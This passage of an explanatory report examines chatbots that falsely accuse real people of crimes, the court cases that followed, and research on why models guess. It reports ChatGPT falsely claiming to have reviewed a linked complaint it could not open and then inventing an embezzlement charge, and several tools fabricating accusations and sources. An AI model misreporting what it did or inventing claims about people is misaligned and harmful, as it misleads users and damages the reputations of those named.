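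The figures don't measure how often manipulation occurred, because someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message and then sends it may have made a sensible choice. The classifier also made mistakes, although its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. An initial filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they would not have counted a user who regretted the advice a week later. Actual harm was therefore probably more common than the table suggests.

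Among rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

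Google has published a much lower figure for AI Overviews, reporting harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content for fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries that produced an overview. This isn't comparable with the Claude study, because a short search answer leaves little room for the escalation seen in long personal conversations, and because Google counted breaches of its own rules. No company seems to have published a similar rate for insults and threats in chatbot conversations, so outsiders can't tell how rare replies like Sydney's or Gemini's are.

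## Defamatory output and the court cases

In the best-known cases of chatbots falsely accusing people, nobody has produced a web page that made the accusation first. The chatbots linked real crimes to the wrong people, made accusations up, or misread pages that the software had retrieved.

### Real crimes, wrong person

In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned that ChatGPT's answers said he had gone to prison for bribery. The scandal was real and involved a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, but Hood was the employee who had reported it. He threatened to sue OpenAI and later dropped the matter. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had spent years covering criminal trials. In 2024 answers from Microsoft's Copilot described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had written about, including child abuse.

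Both men's names appeared in accurate text, close to descriptions of crimes. A model trained on such text learns to associate the name with the crime, but it may learn much less about who did what. For example, a trial report can describe the offence for twenty sentences and name its reporter only once, at the top, without stating that the reporter had no part in the crime.

The chatbot therefore inherited an association from its text, but the falsehood wasn't in the text itself. Deleting defamatory pages from the corpus wouldn't prevent this mistake, and deleting all court reporting would remove a lot of accurate knowledge. ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it described Hood, so the association probably came from training. Copilot could search the web, so it may have confused Bernklau's role when processing his articles.

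A lawsuit against Google seems to involve the same mistake. James Keene went to prison for drug dealing and helped the FBI there by befriending a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall, as later told in the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He alleges that another overview, in June 2026, placed him in Butner, North Carolina, where Hall is serving a life sentence. One overview cited Wikipedia, but Keene says the article contained no such claim.

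### Accusations without a source

The best-documented fabrication concerns Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what happened. It argues the company's side but cites chat logs and sworn testimony.

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the group's board, asked ChatGPT about the lawsuit:

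1. He pasted in parts of the complaint, the document that sets out the group's claims. ChatGPT summarised them accurately.
2. In a new conversation, he gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint. It replied that it couldn't open web pages.
3. He sent the link again. This time ChatGPT wrote that it had reviewed the document, and described embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation.
4. He asked once more, and ChatGPT named the defendant as Mark Walters.

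Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer and had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The model had no internet connection and its training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have learned about the complaint in training or looked it up. The next day, Riehl and Walters entered the same words and didn't get the accusation again. This suggests the accusation was a guess drawn from many possible continuations, because the model would probably have repeated a claim it had memorised.

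The training text still contributed to the output. Walters was a spokesman for the foundation, so the two names had probably appeared together, and embezzlement by a treasurer is a plausible subject for a lawsuit. The model had learned the form of a legal complaint and made up the details.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT in 2024 who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the crime, but it got his home town and the number and sex of his children right. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority, arguing that European law requires personal data to be accurate and that a disclaimer doesn't change this.

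Robby Starbuck, a conservative American activist, has sued Google over statements he says its AI tools made about him. The ruling by Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists 22 such statements, allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include rape accusations, a shooting, abuse of an ex-wife who doesn't exist, and a conviction for assault. Starbuck alleges that the tools also made up the sources they cited. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

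The details mostly changed from one day to the next, as one would expect of guesses. But on four different days the tools generated the false claim that Starbuck took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, which a Meta chatbot had also generated earlier. Two companies' models are unlikely to have both invented it by chance. Web text may link conservative activists with the attack so often that both models made the same guess. Google's tools may also have drawn on news coverage of Starbuck's earlier lawsuit against Meta, since that coverage repeated the claim along with his denial.

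### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model can make false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The argument compares writing statements with judging them. In a hypothetical test, a model has to tell true statements from false ones, where half are true and half are random false ones. Apart from small corrections, a base model's error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate on this test. If it misjudges 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of what it writes will be wrong.

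Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has read. Suppose a corpus states 100 million birthdays, and 20 million of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical method devised by Alan Turing uses this 20% share to estimate how much is missing from the sample. By this estimate, about 20% of any further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus.

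For those people, the true date looks no more likely to the model than the 364 false ones, so a guess is almost always wrong. For a share s of facts seen once and N training statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In the example, this gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, minus δ. Here δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. The lower bound is also close to the best possible result, since a model with δ = 0 can have an error rate not much above 20%.

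Kalai and Santosh Vempala had derived an earlier version of this floor in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without allowing for questions or the answer "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) explains that the simplest form of that result assumes no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for accusations, since a model can learn that very few people are murderers. The theory therefore explains why a model guesses, but not why it guesses that someone committed a crime.

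Errors copied from the corpus add to this minimum. Kalai and colleagues treat such copying as a separate cause of error, and note that post-training reduces some of these errors, including the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for.

A finished chatbot can avoid false statements despite the floor on base-model errors. For example, it could answer from a fixed list of facts and say "I don't know" to everything else. A base model instead imitates its corpus, where people who write about a birthday usually give a date. Post-training could teach it to admit ignorance more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such admissions. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

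Under the usual scoring, a correct answer gets one point and anything else gets zero. A model that is only 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from saying it doesn't know, so developers who train for high scores encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. The same guess would then score an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9, or −8 points. Their argument is based on a proof and a survey of tests, so it still needs an experiment that changes the scoring, retrains a model and counts its false statements.

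### People about whom little is written

Chatbots are wrong much more often about private people, about whom little is written, than about famous people. The average error rate does not show this difference. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many documents. An ordinary person's birthday might appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

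Private people are also less able to correct the record. Walters told his radio audience that the accusation was false, but Holmen had no such audience. Someone who looks up a job applicant or a new neighbour may find nothing to check the chatbot's answer against.

The corpus probably affects what kind of guess a model makes. Long articles that name an otherwise unknown person and describe their family and home town are often about a crime or an accident. Once a model starts writing about a private person in this style, a murder trial may become a likely continuation, even though hardly anyone has been on trial for murder. This would explain the answer about Holmen, though nobody seems to have tested the explanation. Even clean, accurate crime news in the corpus could have this effect.

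### Misread web pages

Retrieval should help with people and companies that appear rarely in training, because the model can look them up. But the model can misread what it finds. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview. According to *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025), the overview said that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, so the overview probably combined reports of those cases with Wolf River's name.

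Similar names can cause the same problem. Lambert also describes how Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft in 2023 because Bing had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Each fact in Bing's answer could have come from an accurate page about one of the two men.

Misreading a source is easier to diagnose than fabrication, because anyone can open the linked pages and check whether they support the answer. Software could also compare each sentence with the retrieved page before showing it to the user, but filtering the training corpus won't fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues say that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the system finds nothing useful.

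### Where the cases stand

| Case | Latest known step | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | OpenAI won in May 2025 | Walters couldn't prove any part of his claim |
| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | Settlement in August 2025 | Nothing |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Judge refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026 | The claim could possibly succeed |
| Keene v. Google, Illinois | Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026 | Part of the case may proceed |
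| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | Case returned to state court in January 2026 | Only which court should hear it |
| Battle v. Microsoft, Maryland | Court sent the dispute to private arbitration | Nothing about the accusation |
| AI Overviews case, Germany | Temporary injunction in June 2026, which Google is challenging | Google is responsible for the text |

Only the Walters case has reached judgment on a full set of evidence. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 for three separate reasons.

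The statement was not defamatory in the circumstances. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about false output, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl himself didn't believe it, and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

OpenAI was also not at fault. In American law a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Private people usually need to prove only negligence. Cason held that Walters was a public figure but had proved neither actual malice nor negligence. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters offered no evidence of what a careful AI company would have done differently and didn't challenge OpenAI's expert.

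Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He admitted that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI to retract it.

Lambert points out that this was one trial court's view of unusual facts. Only one person saw the accusation, and he knew it was wrong. Wolf River Electric says customers ended their contracts after reading the claim about the company, so its case could test what happens when readers believe a chatbot and someone loses money.

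Starbuck's case against Google is at a much earlier stage. Adams had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true and ask only whether success was possible. Google had accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether such claims are viable. She also refused to rely on Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them. Her decision is therefore not a finding of liability. Walters's case also survived a motion to dismiss, in Cason's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (January 2024), but he lost the following year.

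The German court went further. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the court treated an AI Overview as Google's own content, ordered the company to stop spreading the false claims, and held that a warning to check the information was not enough to protect Google. The order is temporary, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the ruling.

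### Who should be liable

Much of the dispute is about disclaimers. In the Keene case, Google argued that the warnings attached to AI Overviews would keep ordinary users from taking them as fact, according to Mealey's, in *Google* (2026). Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports that Walters answered a similar argument from OpenAI by calling the company "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a rumour while saying it may not be true. Goldman notes that if a disclaimer is always enough, there is little point in bringing these cases.

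The person accused never agreed to the disclaimer, and readers can't tell from a general warning which sentence is false. The warning is also somewhat at odds with how people use the product, which is to get answers. The disclaimer was a stronger defense in Walters's case because Riehl already had the real complaint and had seen ChatGPT invent things before.

The best argument against automatic liability is that a company can take great care and still produce some false statements. Cason reasoned that if knowing about possible errors were enough to prove negligence, no company could operate a large language model without being liable for every mistake. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, supports her ruling because it gives companies a reason to warn users and reduce errors (AEI, 2025). It adds that if a newspaper printed a chatbot's false claim, the person harmed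 would have a better chance of winning a case against the newspaper.

On the other side, Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold the companies accountable for the harm their products cause. The German court reasoned that only Google could correct the system that produced the answer. Goldman also sees a problem with judging companies by industry standards, because a leading company such as OpenAI largely sets those standards itself.

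Research on fabrication weakens one part of the companies' defence. OpenAI's expert in the Walters case said it was "nearly impossible" to predict and prevent every such error. That may be true of individual errors, but Kalai and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, show that a developer can reduce the number of errors by having the model decline to answer more often. A court could reasonably ask whether a company rewarded its model for guessing about named people when it could have rewarded it for saying "I don't know".

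One compromise is to hold a company liable only for accusations that continue after someone has reported them, so that it isn't punished for errors it didn't know about. Walters never contacted OpenAI before suing. But Starbuck says he wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements, and Keene says AI Overviews kept making false claims long after he had complained.

A company can correct a model that repeatedly confuses two people, but a model that is guessing may produce a different accusation next time. The surest remedy is to block answers about the person. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to write the name Brian Hood. This prevents the accusation, but it also blocks accurate information about him and everyone else with the same name.

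### What court records show about causes

The Walters records are unusually informative because the two sides had to exchange evidence. They include the prompts, the replies, the model version and the failed attempts to reproduce the error. Nobody could have ruled out retrieval without those details. Part of the file was sealed in November 2024 and stayed closed to the public until Cason (2025), in *Walters Unsealing Order*, granted a request from a legal clinic at New York University.

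Most of the other cases provide much less, often only one side's allegations. For example, Starbuck alleges in his complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), that Google spread lies about him for nearly two years. Settlements and private arbitration usually leave no public findings.

A ruling at this stage establishes little about causes, as two of Starbuck's allegations show. He alleges that Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately biased it against people its executives disagreed with. Adams accepted both as possible because she had no evidence to the contrary. But the AI's statements are very weak evidence. A language model doesn't automatically have access to usage records or to its developers' motives, and it can make up an exact number just as easily as it can make up a birthday. Google's own logs would be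 a much better source.

News reports of the cases contain errors too. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) says the ruling could make Google liable for statements by Bard, an earlier chatbot, but Adams treated those statements as background, and the claim concerns the 22 statements from 2025. *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (Thyagarajan, 2025) says ChatGPT had called Walters a plaintiff, but it had called him the defendant. Future models may train on these articles and could inherit some of their errors.

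To find out whether an accusation came from the corpus, an expert would need the exact prompt, the model version and any retrieved pages. They would then run the prompt many times and search the training text for the person's name near the alleged crime. None of these rulings depended on such a search. Courts ask whether readers could have believed the statement, whether the company was at fault and whether the person suffered harm, and they can answer all three questions without knowing where the statement came from.
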